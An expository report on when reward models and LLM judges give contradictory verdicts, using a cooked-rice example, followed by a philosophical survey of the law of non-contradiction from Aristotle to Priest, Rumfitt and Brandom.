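# Consistency and contradictory outputs of reward models and LLM judges

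## Learned graders and what counts as a contradictory verdict

A learned grader is a machine-learning system that scores or judges the output of an AI system. Most of those outputs are texts from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write one small piece (a token) at a time. They write far more than people can read, and open-ended questions often have no answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential study of using such graders, was motivated by this problem, because human ratings required a lot of money and labour and rule-based programs could hardly assess free-form answers.

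The two main kinds of grader are reward models and LLM judges. A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences and assigns a number to an output. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to give its verdict, score or preference in words.

Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce replies that earn higher scores. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) also mentions using them to evaluate models at scale and to guide a search for better replies at the time of use. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists benchmark scoring, reward modelling and content moderation as uses of LLM judges. A grader's verdict can therefore determine which replies a model learns to produce, which model tops a leaderboard and which texts a platform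 removes.

Whether one grader can call the same output both acceptable and unacceptable depends partly on its design, since only some designs rule this out, and partly on what counts as "the same" output.

### How a reward model arrives at a number

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. An engineer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into one number. *Reward Auditor* (2025) writes this as R(x, y) = W · h, where x is the prompt, y is the reply, h is the list of internal values at the last token and W is a set of learned weights. This report writes the resulting number as r(x, y).

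The weights come from comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose one, and the training procedure assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training then minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the comparisons, which pushes the chosen reply's score above the rejected one's. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted preference.

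Training on comparisons doesn't set a score above which a reply is acceptable, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to add a threshold afterwards. Because the two replies in a comparison share a prompt, the constant added to both scores could also differ from prompt to prompt without changing the training loss. A score of 0.3 on a cooking question therefore may not represent the same quality as 0.3 on a tax question. Outcome reward models, a less common type, don't have this problem. Their training data label each solution correct or incorrect, so their output is a probability of correctness and a threshold of one half is meaningful.

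### How an LLM judge arrives at a verdict

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing instructions and the material to be judged. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives a minimal template, in which the judge reads an article and a sentence and answers "Yes" or "No" on whether the article supports the sentence. The MT-Bench study uses a longer prompt, which instructs the model to act as an impartial judge of two assistants' answers, give a brief explanation, and end with a fixed, machine-readable marker for the winner or a tie.

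*From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes all such grading with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result. In pointwise grading (n = 1), the judge gets one output and returns a score or a verdict. In pairwise grading (n = 2), it chooses between two outputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) divides reward models the same way. The number of comparisons in pairwise grading grows with the square of the number of candidates, while pointwise scores may miss small differences and tend to change from one judge model to another.

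A language model's output is partly random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the verdict is a single word and the model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1, which is odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) therefore defines a judge's run as a random mapping from the question, the responses, the prompt template and the settings to an output.

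Some graders fall between scalar reward models and judges. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models from generative ones, which write a critique from which a program extracts the score. *RRC* (2026) describes using the probability of the preference token as the reward, which turns a judge back into something like a scalar reward model. The same network can therefore belong to either design, depending on whether the engineer samples a token or uses its probability.

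### The law of contradiction

According to the law of non-contradiction (also called the law of contradiction), which goes back to Aristotle, the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) separates three versions in Aristotle's text. One is about things and their properties, another is about what anyone can believe, and the third is that opposite assertions are not true together.

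Grading mostly needs the version of the law of non-contradiction that applies to statements, which is that contradictory statements cannot both be true. A grader can still print "acceptable" and then "unacceptable", but at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Two verdicts by one grader form a contradictory pair if they concern the same output, apply the same standard and cannot both be right.

For example, a user asks a chatbot, "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and it replies, "Up to four days, if you chill it soon after cooking." The reply meets the standard if a reader can follow the advice safely. The scores and probabilities for this example are invented.

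A verdict applies to a reply together with its prompt, so a grader can pass a reply to one prompt and fail the same reply to another without contradicting itself. For example, "Up to four days" might pass as an answer about how long rice keeps and fail as an answer about raw mince.

Two verdicts on a reply contradict each other only if they judge it by the same standard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes that safety grading can involve several criteria, such as whether the reply helps, whether it carries enough warnings and whether it is an outright refusal. A refusal to discuss rice, for example, would be safe but unhelpful. A judge that passes it for harm and fails it for helpfulness has given two compatible verdicts, which appear contradictory only if someone drops the labels and records them as "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

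The qualification about time refers to when the reply has the property being judged, not when the grader judges it. The reply's text does not change overnight, so if a grader passes it on Monday and fails it on Tuesday by the same standard, the two verdicts cannot both be right. They could both be right if the developer rewrote the standard between the two verdicts.

The question must also be the same for two verdicts to contradict each other. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight models moral vignettes in six languages, and they stress that the meaning of a "yes" depends on which proposition it affirms. A "no" to "Isn't this reply acceptable?" may mean that the reply isn't acceptable, or it may reject the doubt in the question and mean that the reply is acceptable. Two answers can express the same judgment even if one begins with "yes" and the other with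 "no", so comparing only those words will find contradictions that aren't there.

How two verdicts conflict also depends on the scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, a dog cannot be both black all over and white all over, but it can be brown. "Acceptable" and "unacceptable" are contradictories only if the scale has nothing between them. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on a scale of yes, partial and no. "Yes" and "no" on the same output cannot both be right, but both are wrong if the truth is "partial", so ruling out "yes" does not imply "no".

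For the same reason, some published test questions are slightly less reliable as tests of contradiction than they look. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) pairs "The hospital should override the refusal" with "The hospital should not override the refusal" as two probes of one judgment. Agreeing with both is incoherent. But if "should not" expresses a duty to refrain, as it ordinarily does, rejecting both can be coherent, because overriding might be permissible without being required.

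### A reward model with a threshold

Let t be the threshold. Two lines settle the case of an identical input:

The verdict is "acceptable" if r(x, y) ≥ t and "unacceptable" otherwise. A fixed r gives only one number for (x, y), so it can't produce both verdicts with the same t.

Suppose r(x, y) = 0.3 for the rice reply and t = 0. The reply then passes on every run. Liu and colleagues count this as a drawback, because repeated sampling from a scalar model yields the same reward each time and so cannot improve the estimate.

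The argument assumes identical input, unchanged weights and exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding differences between machines might push a score very close to t across it. Rewording the prompt causes a more serious problem. Let x′ be "For how many days can I keep cooked rice in the fridge?" and suppose r(x′, y) = −0.2, so the reply now fails. The function can return different scores for x and x′ because they are different inputs, but a person who reads the two prompts as the same question will find the verdicts contradictory.

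Wu and colleagues show a reward model from near the top of a public ranking reversing its preference between two replies after a change of a few words that kept the meaning. They say a good reward model should give similar scores to inputs with the same meaning. But similar scores can still produce contradictory verdicts if the verdict depends on a threshold. If the threshold is zero, for example, 0.01 and −0.01 fall on opposite sides of it. Wu and colleagues also concede that rewording can change a reply's quality (wrapping it in quotation marks arguably makes its style worse), so they mainly test whether the ranking of two replies stays the same when both are changed in the same way.

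Adding a second reward model can also bring the conflict back. Define r₂(x, y) = r(x, y) − 0.5. The constant cancels in every comparison, so r₂ predicts the same preferences as r, but it gives the rice reply −0.2. With both thresholds at zero, one model passes the reply and the other fails it, although comparison data could not distinguish them. Separately trained models differ by much more than a constant. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that ten such models gave very different rankings of one-token answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", even when the models came from the same developer. Two graders that disagree count as one grader contradicting itself only if a developer reports their outputs as the verdict of a single system.

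The word "inconsistency" has another use in this literature. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, call a reward model consistent if it scores a reply higher with its own instruction than with a similar-looking one, and higher than a reply that belongs to the other instruction. A model can do badly on that test by making the same errors every time, without ever returning two different verdicts on one input.

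### A judge that samples its verdict

Now give the rice reply to an LLM judge with the question "Is this reply acceptable?" and suppose that it returns "acceptable" with probability p and "unacceptable" otherwise. Two independent runs disagree if the reply passes and then fails, which has probability p(1 − p), or fails and then passes, which has probability (1 − p)p. The disagreement rate is the sum,

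2p(1 − p).

If a grader gives one of two verdicts with probability p on each independent run, two runs contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this is 0.32, or about one pair in three. The rate is highest at p = 0.5, where half of all pairs disagree, and is zero only when p is 0 or 1. A contradiction becomes more likely with more runs. The chance that n runs are not unanimous is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.67 for five runs at p = 0.8.

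The disagreement rate differs from the flip rate Yagubyan uses, which is the share of repeated runs that do not return the most common verdict. For this judge, the flip rate approaches about 0.20 as the number of runs grows, while the disagreement rate is 0.32. When flips are rare, the disagreement rate is nearly double the flip rate, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

The law sets a minimum error rate for the judge on this reply, even if nobody knows whether four-day-old rice is safe. If the scale has no middle option and the standard settles the case, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the judge is wrong in either 20% or 80% of its runs.

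The contents of the two verdicts strictly contradict each other, but no single run produces both. The separate runs amount to one speaker taking both sides only if there is a single speaker behind them.

Lambert calls temperature 0 a common trick for reducing the variance of a judge's ratings. In principle, it makes the verdict deterministic, so the rice reply passes every time. Yagubyan still found some variation at temperature 0, and lists reasons why a commercial service may vary, including how it batches requests and rounding in its arithmetic. An engineer could instead read the probability 0.8 and compare it with a threshold of 0.5. This makes the judge a pointwise reward model for practical purposes, so the two-line argument applies again. With either method, the judge still assigns a probability of 0.2 to the opposite verdict, but the final verdict doesn't show it.

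### A judge asked two questions

Suppose the developer asks about the rice reply twice, in separate prompts. The judge answers "yes" to "Is this reply acceptable?" with probability 0.8 and "yes" to "Is this reply unacceptable?" with probability 0.6. A coherent judge's two probabilities would sum to 1, but this judge computes each from its own prompt, and nothing in its design requires them to sum to 1.

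If the draws are independent, the judge answers "yes" to both questions with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "no" to both with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. On a scale without a middle, both results are contradictions, so the total probability of a contradiction is 0.56. On a scale with a middle, two "no" answers don't contradict each other, since they may mean "partly". If the second probability had been 0.2, as it should have been, the 0.56 would fall to 0.32, which equals 2p(1 − p), and the remaining contradictions would be due to chance alone.

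Setting the temperature to 0 makes contradictions more frequent in this design. "Yes" is the likelier answer to both questions, so the judge answers "yes" to both on every run, which makes its verdicts repeatable but always contradictory.

Huang and colleagues separate a judge's verdict from its bias towards "yes" or "no" by converting both answers to the same proposition, here "the reply is acceptable". The invented judge supports this proposition in 0.8 of its answers when asked whether the reply is acceptable, and in 0.4 when asked whether it is unacceptable (the share of "no"). The average, 0.6, serves as the judgment, and half the difference, 0.2, measures the judge's tendency to say "yes" whatever the question. In their measurements of plain questions, every combination of model and language tended towards "no" instead, so the contradiction to watch for in current models may be answering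 "no" to both questions.

The two questions need not be negations of each other, either. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a case in which changing only the requested output format changed what the model committed to. Suppose the rice judge returns "acceptable" when asked for a word and 2 when asked for a score from 1 to 5. Those results conflict only if someone has decided that a 2 is not acceptable.

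### A judge that compares

Pairwise grading requires a second reply to compare with the four-day rice reply. Let z be "A day or two at most, and reheat it until it steams." The judge picks the four-day reply with probability 0.7 when that reply comes first in the prompt, and with probability 0.4 when it comes second. At temperature 0 it therefore picks whichever reply comes first. This is position bias, a tendency to prefer an output because of its place in the prompt. If the question is which reply is better, and order doesn't affect quality, then the verdicts "four days is better" and "a day or two is better" contradict each other.

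Many evaluators run both orders for this reason. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice of recording a tie when the two orders disagree. This replaces the contradiction with a verdict ("equally good") that neither run returned. They also found that ties of various kinds cause most of the failures when they check whether a judge's comparisons form a consistent ranking.

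A pairwise verdict shows which of two replies the grader prefers, not whether either is acceptable. If two replies about rice were both unsafe, one would still win, so a grader can prefer a reply and also judge it unsafe without contradicting itself. It is also consistent for a reply to lose to one alternative and beat another.

A judge that compares three replies in pairs can produce a preference cycle, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. No two of these verdicts contradict each other, because each concerns a different pair. If "better" is transitive, however, the three verdicts cannot all be right. A scalar reward model cannot produce a cycle, because the first reply's score would have to be larger than itself.

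A judge's scores can also conflict with its comparisons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tests for this by having a judge score each answer twice, averaging the scores, and checking whether the higher-scoring answer also wins head to head. Wang and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a judge that gives both rice replies 4 out of 5 and then prefers one is also inconsistent. This seems logically too strict, since underlying qualities of 4.3 and 3.8 would both round to 4, and Wang and colleagues themselves attribute much of the effect to the coarse scale. If the judge gives the four-day reply 3 and its rival 4 but then prefers the four-day reply, the verdicts contradict each other, provided that the score and the comparison apply the same standard.

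| Design | Possible conflict on the rice reply | Strictly a contradiction? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reward model, one threshold, identical input | None: 0.3 is above 0 on every run | No conflict can arise |
| Same reward model, reworded prompt | Passes at 0.3, fails at −0.2 | Only if the two prompts mean the same |
| Second reward model | One passes it at 0.3, the other fails it at −0.2 | No, unless a developer reports the two as one grader |
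| Judge that samples its verdict, p = 0.8 | Two runs disagree with probability 0.32 | Yes, between runs; no single run contains both verdicts |
| Judge asked "acceptable?" and "unacceptable?" | "Yes" to both (0.48) or "no" to both (0.08) | Yes for a double "yes"; for a double "no" only if the scale has no middle |
| Pairwise judge, order swapped | Whichever reply comes first wins at temperature 0 | Yes, if order has no bearing on which is better |
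| Pairwise judge, three replies | A preference cycle | Not between any two verdicts; all three cannot be right if "better" is transitive |
| Score against comparison | Scores 3 against a rival's 4, then wins the comparison | Yes, if both apply the same standard; equal scores followed by a preference are compatible |

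## What binds a language user to the law of contradiction

If one cook labels a tub of rice "safe to eat" and another labels it "not safe to eat", neither has been inconsistent. A single cook who writes both labels is obliged to explain the contradiction. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to work out where that obligation comes from and whether a speaker could opt out of it.

### Aristotle's refutation

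In Book IV (Γ) of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle calls the law of contradiction the most certain of all principles, because nobody can be mistaken about it and anyone who knows anything must already have it. This makes it hard to prove, since a proof starts from something firmer than its conclusion. Aristotle thinks people who demand a proof anyway lack education. If everything needed a proof, the proofs would never end, so some principle has to go unproved, and these people can't name one that better qualifies.

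He still needed an answer for anyone who denied the law. Lear (1980), in *Proof by refutation*, calls the theories of Heraclitus, who seemed to deny it, an embarrassment to Aristotle, who held that people grasp first principles by direct insight. Aristotle's answer is a "negative demonstration", or refutation, which starts from something the opponent supplies:

1. The opponent says something. He needn't state that anything is or isn't the case, because he could then complain that Aristotle had assumed the point at issue. He only has to use a word that signifies something, both to himself and to someone else.
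2. The word has a definite meaning. Aristotle picks "man" and lets it mean "two-footed animal". Several meanings would do no harm, since each could have its own word. But a word with endlessly many meanings has none, and a person who had only such words couldn't reason even with himself.
3. Having one meaning differs from applying to one thing. "Man", "white" and "musical" may all apply to the same pale musician without meaning the same. So the opponent can't escape by pointing out that a man is also white, and that being white is not being a man.
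4. If it is true to call something a man, it must be a two-footed animal, because that is what the word means. "Must" here means that it is impossible for the thing not to be one.
5. So it can't be true at the same time to say that the same thing is not a man.

Aristotle can't refute an opponent who says nothing, but he thinks it absurd to reason with someone who won't reason about anything, and compares such a person to a plant. If the opponent does speak, he has started the refutation himself, "for while disowning reason he listens to reason".

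The opponent might answer "Is this a man?" with "Yes, and also not a man." Aristotle replies that this breaks the rules of question and answer. The thing is also white, large and countless other things, and an answer that adds one of these should add them all, which nobody could finish doing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* compares Aristotle's method of refutation with that of Socrates, who got people to agree to claims that conflicted with their original proposal. Socrates' method would be useless against someone who doesn't mind a conflict, so Aristotle looks for at least one thing that the opponent means without also meaning its opposite. The entry also likens the refutation to a transcendental argument, which starts from something we plainly do, such as speaking meaningfully, and works back to what makes it possible. Such arguments don't settle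 whether the law is true or speakers merely can't do without it, and scholars disagree about which Aristotle wanted to show.

Aristotle has a further argument that applies to people who say nothing but go on living. He asks why a man who thinks he should walk to Megara sets off instead of staying at home, and why he steers around a well instead of walking into it. The man evidently judges that falling in is worse than not falling in, not that it is equally good and not good. Likewise, a man in Libya who imagines one night that he is in Athens doesn't get up and head for the Odeum, an Athenian concert hall.

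This argument from conduct applies to people whom the argument from speech can't reach, but it proves less, because someone might act as if falling were bad without believing that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Aristotle's behalf that the sceptic must then explain what this "as-if belief" is, and that it may commit him to the law as much as real belief would.

### Things, truth and belief

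The refutation bears differently on Aristotle's three versions of the law, which are about things, truth and belief. Lukasiewicz (1971) treats the first two as equivalent for Aristotle in *On the Principle of Contradiction in Aristotle*, a translation of his 1910 essay. Aristotle defines a statement as true if it says of what is that it is, or of what is not that it is not. So if a man can't both be and not be in Megara, the statements "he is in Megara" and "he is not in Megara" can't both be true, and the reverse also holds.

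The version about belief is a different kind of claim, about what can go on in one mind. Aristotle argues that nobody can believe both that something is so and that it isn't, because these beliefs are contrary states and one thing can't be in contrary states at once. The *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* entry finds a confusion here. If B(p) means "a person believes that p", the law rules out B(p) together with not-B(p), since they can't both have and lack a belief. It doesn't rule out B(p) together with B(not-p), since then they have two beliefs.

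Lukasiewicz adds that only experience could show whether a mind can hold both, and that nobody had done the research. He quotes the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who asked whether the supposed law holds for the insane, people with fever and animals. Lear defends Aristotle by narrowing the claim to contradictions that the believer recognises. Someone who doesn't know that Sparta and Lacedaemon are the same place can believe that Menelaus was king of one but not the other, and on Lear's reading Aristotle never meant to deny that. Even the narrower claim is a conjecture about psychology, however, and some people in the history of philosophy have at least said that they believe open contradictions.

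The version about belief works better as a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it could be read this way, as saying that nobody can *rationally* believe that a thing both is and isn't so. *The Law of Non-Contradiction* (Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb, 2004), a collection of essays for and against the law, lists a norm of this kind separately from the claims that no contradiction is true and that nothing has contradictory properties. The norm is the version that could bind a speaker, because there would be no point in telling people not to believe contradictions if believing them were impossible.

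### Lukasiewicz's objections

Lukasiewicz examined each of Aristotle's proofs and rejected them all. He thinks the steps about "man" show that if something is a man, then it can't be not-a-man. He calls this the principle of double negation and distinguishes it from the law of contradiction, which needs the word "and", as in "nothing is both a man and not a man". He supports the distinction with impossible objects such as the greatest prime number, which in his view satisfy double negation but violate the law of contradiction. This objection now looks weak, because in standard modern logic each principle follows from the other, and few logicians would count the greatest prime number as an object.

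Lukasiewicz's complaint about essences is harder to answer. The argument works for "man" because Socrates is essentially a man and couldn't exist without being one. Lukasiewicz says this establishes the law at best for the essences of things, and leaves open whether Socrates could be both pale and not pale. Lear concedes that the argument's steps persuade only someone who accepts Aristotle's view of substances, the individual things that have such essences.

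Lukasiewicz also argues that the proofs that derive an absurdity are circular. They have the form "if the law failed, such-and-such would be true; it isn't true; so the law holds". But an opponent who allows contradictions can agree that the absurd result is not true and say that it is also true.

The objection that matters most here concerns what Aristotle refutes. The law is a universal claim:

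for every statement p, p and not-p are not both true.

An opponent needs only one exception to deny the law of contradiction, but the absurd results Aristotle draws from denying it require far more contradictions than that. He argues, for example, that a man, a wall and a trireme (a warship) would all be the same thing, which follows if every statement is true together with its negation. By the end of the chapter he argues that someone who takes four things for five is less wrong than someone who takes them for a thousand, so something must be nearer the truth. An opponent who thinks that contradictions are rare can agree. Lukasiewicz concludes that Aristotle refuted the claim that everything is contradictory, but not the claim that something is.

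Lear offers a partial defence. If the opponent claims that "man" and "not-man" mean the same thing, both words would apply to everything, since everything is either a man or not a man, and the law would fail universally after all. This argument works against an opponent who makes that very strange claim about meaning, but not against one who accepts that the words differ in meaning and claims that both apply to some unusual case.

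Lukasiewicz thought the law had no logical worth and was valid only as an assumption, but he wanted to keep it for practical and ethical reasons, calling it "the sole weapon against error and falsehood". Without it, a man falsely accused of murder could prove that he killed nobody and still not be cleared, because the charge could also be true. On this view, people hold one another to the law because they need protection from mistakes and lies. The example supports only a limited law, though. The court needs "he killed her" to exclude "he did not kill her", but it could manage if some odd statement in logic were both true and false.

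### Could some contradictions be true?

The philosopher and logician Graham Priest is the best-known defender of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. The usual example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it isn't true. If it isn't true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. If the sentence has to be either true or not true, it is therefore both.

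Many logicians would reject the last step of the argument by denying that either supposition has to hold. Others restrict what sentences can express about their own truth. Priest accepts the conclusion, and his critics suspect that this commits him to accepting every other statement too. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, a result called explosion. From p it follows that p or q, for any q. Given not-p as well, q follows. So if the liar sentence were both true and not true, any false statement, such as "the moon is made of rice", would follow from it.

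The dialetheist answers that not-p lets us eliminate p from "p or q" only if it excludes p. Suppose p is both true and false, and q is only false. Then "p or q" is true because p is, and not-p is also true, but q isn't, so the inference fails. Logics built to keep a contradiction from implying everything are called paraconsistent. Priest, Beall and Armour-Garb distinguish two uses of the word "contradiction", one for a statement joined to its own negation and one for a statement whose truth would make everything true. A dialetheist accepts a few contradictions in the first sense but rejects those in the second.

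The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contradiction shows that the two sides remain far apart. The logician Timothy Smiley compared dialetheism and classical negation to relativity and Newton's physics, which agree in familiar areas and diverge at the margins. The philosopher David Lewis was certain that no truth has a true negation, however perplexing the subject. Neither remark is an argument that would persuade the other side. But Priest does seem to have shown that someone can deny that the law holds universally and still talk intelligibly. This is a problem for the strong reading of Aristotle, on which every speaker must accept that no contradiction is true.

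A weaker conclusion still holds. Lear argues that Aristotle's point doesn't depend on substances, because to assert anything is to exclude other possibilities. If someone says that the rice is safe and then immediately says that it isn't, without changing his mind or drawing a distinction, he has cancelled his first statement rather than told his listener a second thing about the rice. Lear goes further and concludes that anyone we can interpret as saying anything must believe the law of contradiction, whatever he claims to believe. That seems too strong, since a person could exclude something nearly every time he speaks and still make an exception for the liar sentence, though he couldn't make an exception of everything.

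Dialetheists, who think a statement and its negation are sometimes both true, also need to rule things out, but it isn't obvious how they can express this. If a dialetheist warns you about the rice by saying "It's not safe," her words alone don't exclude its also being safe. Adding "and it isn't both" doesn't help, because that is another negation, which might also be true together with what it negates. Priest answers that rejecting a claim is different from accepting its negation. He gives up the universal law that a statement and its negation are never both true, but keeps a law about speakers, that nobody can accept and reject the same claim at once.

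### Denial as an act of its own

In "Why 'Not'?" (1990), the philosopher Huw Price imagines talking to someone with no sense that claims can conflict. The man says that Fred is in the kitchen and sets off to find him. You tell him that Fred is in the garden. He thanks you, adds that Fred is also in the kitchen, and keeps walking. You say that there is no Fred in the kitchen, and he accepts that as well. Nothing you say can correct him, because he adds each new claim to his beliefs without removing any. Price considers the ability to recognise incompatibility more basic than the word "not", which gives speakers a general way to point it out.

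Ian Rumfitt's "'Yes' and 'No'" (2000) builds a logic on the same idea. Take the question "Is the rice safe?" and write +A for answering yes and −A for answering no. The rules for "not" connect the two answers:

- from +(not A), infer −A, and from −A, infer +(not A);
- from −(not A), infer +A, and from +A, infer −(not A).

Under two further principles, giving both +A and −A is a clash, and if supposing one answer leads to a clash, the speaker may infer the opposite answer. In this system, the prohibition on answering both yes and no to one question applies even before anyone has introduced a word for negation.

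The main objection comes from Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, who thought that denying a claim was just asserting its negation. Someone who says "If the rice is not safe, throw it away" isn't denying anything, but "not" still contributes to the meaning of the sentence. Since a language needs a "not" that can be used within longer sentences, Frege saw no reason to add a separate act of denial. Rumfitt can agree that "not" is part of what a sentence expresses and "no" isn't, but he claims that speakers explain the meaning of "not" through the acts of saying yes and no.

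Rumfitt and Priest disagree about the step from +(not A) to −A. Priest asserts that the liar sentence is not true without rejecting the claim that it is true, so he can't accept that step in every case. But both agree that a speaker who says yes and no to the same question has failed to answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mark Sainsbury's broader version of this idea, which treats negation as a way of deselecting options. If A and B are the only options and exclude each other, selecting A deselects B. The options needn't concern truth. Someone who says "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen" is objecting to a choice of word, so he isn't contradicting himself even though a Volkswagen is a car.

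### Assertion as a commitment

Denial lets a speaker exclude a claim, but it doesn't explain why an assertion she made last week should still count against her. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher, addresses this in *Making It Explicit* (1994) by describing conversation as a game in which everyone keeps score. Suppose Anna says that the rice is safe. Her listeners treat her as committed to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that her son can eat it. They may also ask whether she is entitled to the claim, and she can point out that she chilled the rice within the hour.

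Brandom defines two claims as incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Anna can still commit herself to both "it's safe" and "it isn't safe" by asserting them, and both go on the score. But each commitment removes her entitlement to the other claim, so nobody should rely on either until she withdraws one. This account suits a norm better than Aristotle's claim about belief does, because it allows that a speaker can contradict herself and holds her obliged to withdraw one of the claims when she does.

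Restall (2008), in *Assertion and Denial, Commitment and Entitlement, and Incompatibility (and some consequence)*, compares this scorekeeping with accounts, including Price's and his own, that put assertion and denial on an equal footing. Both approaches can distinguish "A" from "A is warranted". A theory based only on when people may assert things would miss this difference, because anyone in a position to assert that the rice is safe is also in a position to assert that this claim is warranted. But a listener who thinks that Anna never checked the rice can deny that her claim is warranted without denying that the rice is safe. In Brandom's terms, the discovery that nobody has any evidence is incompatible with "it's warranted" but compatible with "it's safe".

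The accounts differ on where the obligation comes from. Price and Rumfitt trace it to a practice of answering and correcting that each speaker has to master. Brandom adds other people, who keep track of a speaker's commitments and can hold her to one even if she has forgotten it or refuses to acknowledge it. His example is a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be very reliable, but it doesn't treat "that's red" as a reason for "that's coloured" or against "that's green", so in Brandom's view it has made no claim.

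Brandom's view makes it harder to say what would happen if a whole community kept track of its members' commitments badly. A solitary diarist is less of a problem, since she can reread yesterday's entry and hold herself to it. Aristotle's requirement that a word signify something both to oneself and to someone else already covers both the community and the diarist.

### Breaking the law and being bound by it

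A chess player who moves a rook diagonally has broken a rule of chess, but a toddler who does the same hasn't, because he isn't playing. Likewise, a person who contradicts himself has broken a norm that applies to him, and the contradiction is no evidence that he was exempt. People constantly contradict themselves because they forget what they said or don't notice that two beliefs conflict, as with Sparta and Lacedaemon. The speaker's response when someone points out the conflict is what matters. He may withdraw one claim, explain that he meant different things, argue that the claims don't conflict, or just shrug. One shrug wouldn't show that he was never bound. But if he shrugged every time, his listeners couldn't find out from him whether the rice was safe, and they would be in the same position as someone trying to tell Price's man where Fred is.

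A speaker who changes his mind doesn't contradict himself, because he gives up the old claim when he takes on the new one. He can deny on Friday what he said on Monday without breaking the law of contradiction, as long as he stops relying on Monday's claim.

Borderline cases are a harder test, because words such as "tall" have no sharp boundary. Lear describes a series of colour patches, devised by the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which each patch looks exactly like the next, although the first is white and the last very dark. There may be no definite answer to whether a patch near the middle is white. Experiments have found that many people accept sentences such as "he is and is not tall" about a man of middling height, but this isn't enough to show that they don't recognise the law.

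Their agreement has at least three explanations. They may mean that he is tall by one standard and not by another, which Aristotle's phrase "in the same respect" already allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar everyday case from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which someone asked whether they were pleased answers, "Well, I was and I wasn't." They may also be using striking wording to say that he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Or they may mean the sentence literally, and so treat the middle of the scale as Priest treats the liar sentence. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right, so the experiments show that people will accept a sentence with the form of a contradiction, but not that they believe a contradiction.

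Even if we take them literally, people who call only those of middling height "tall and not tall" are still excluding something, because they tell listeners roughly how tall the person is. Someone who applied the phrase to everyone, including giants and infants, would tell listeners nothing about anyone's height. The literal reading is therefore a problem for the universal law of contradiction, but not for the requirement that an assertion exclude something.

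Being a speaker whom the law binds therefore doesn't depend on having a clean record. Taken together, and allowing that no one philosopher requires them all, these accounts set the following conditions:

1. **Meaning.** The speaker's words signify something definite, to the speaker and to someone else (Aristotle).
2. **Exclusion.** By asserting one thing the speaker excludes others, and can recognise when two claims conflict (Lear, Price).
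3. **Denial.** The speaker can reject a claim as well as accept it, and treats doing both to the same claim as a failure to answer (Price, Rumfitt, Priest).
4. **Commitment.** An assertion stays on the speaker's account, together with what follows from it, until the speaker withdraws it (Brandom).
5. **Answerability.** When someone points out a conflict, the speaker owes a withdrawal, a distinction or a defence, and is able to give one (Brandom).
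6. **Conduct.** What the speaker does fits one of the two claims and not the other, as when a man walks around the well (Aristotle).

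## Whether a learned grader is such a language user

If a kitchen thermometer shows 4 °C for a tub of rice and 7 °C a second later, at least one reading is wrong. Nobody asks the thermometer to withdraw a reading, but they might ask a cook who had labelled the tub both safe and unsafe to withdraw one of the labels.

A grader that passes the rice reply on Monday and fails it on Tuesday might be like the thermometer, that cook, or two cooks who disagree. Which comparison fits depends on which of four candidates gave the verdict: a scalar reward model, a single run of an LLM judge, the judge model across all its runs, or the deployed grading system together with the people who are responsible for it.

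### Reward models as instruments

A scalar reward model doesn't meet the conditions for being a speaker. The engineer who set the threshold takes a score of 0.3 to mean "acceptable", but the score means nothing to the model. A score of 0.3 rules out a score of −0.2 on the same input only because a function has one value for each input. The model can't reject a claim, keeps no record of earlier scores and can't reply when someone points out a conflict. A training program uses the scores to adjust another model, but the program would use any other numbers in the same way.

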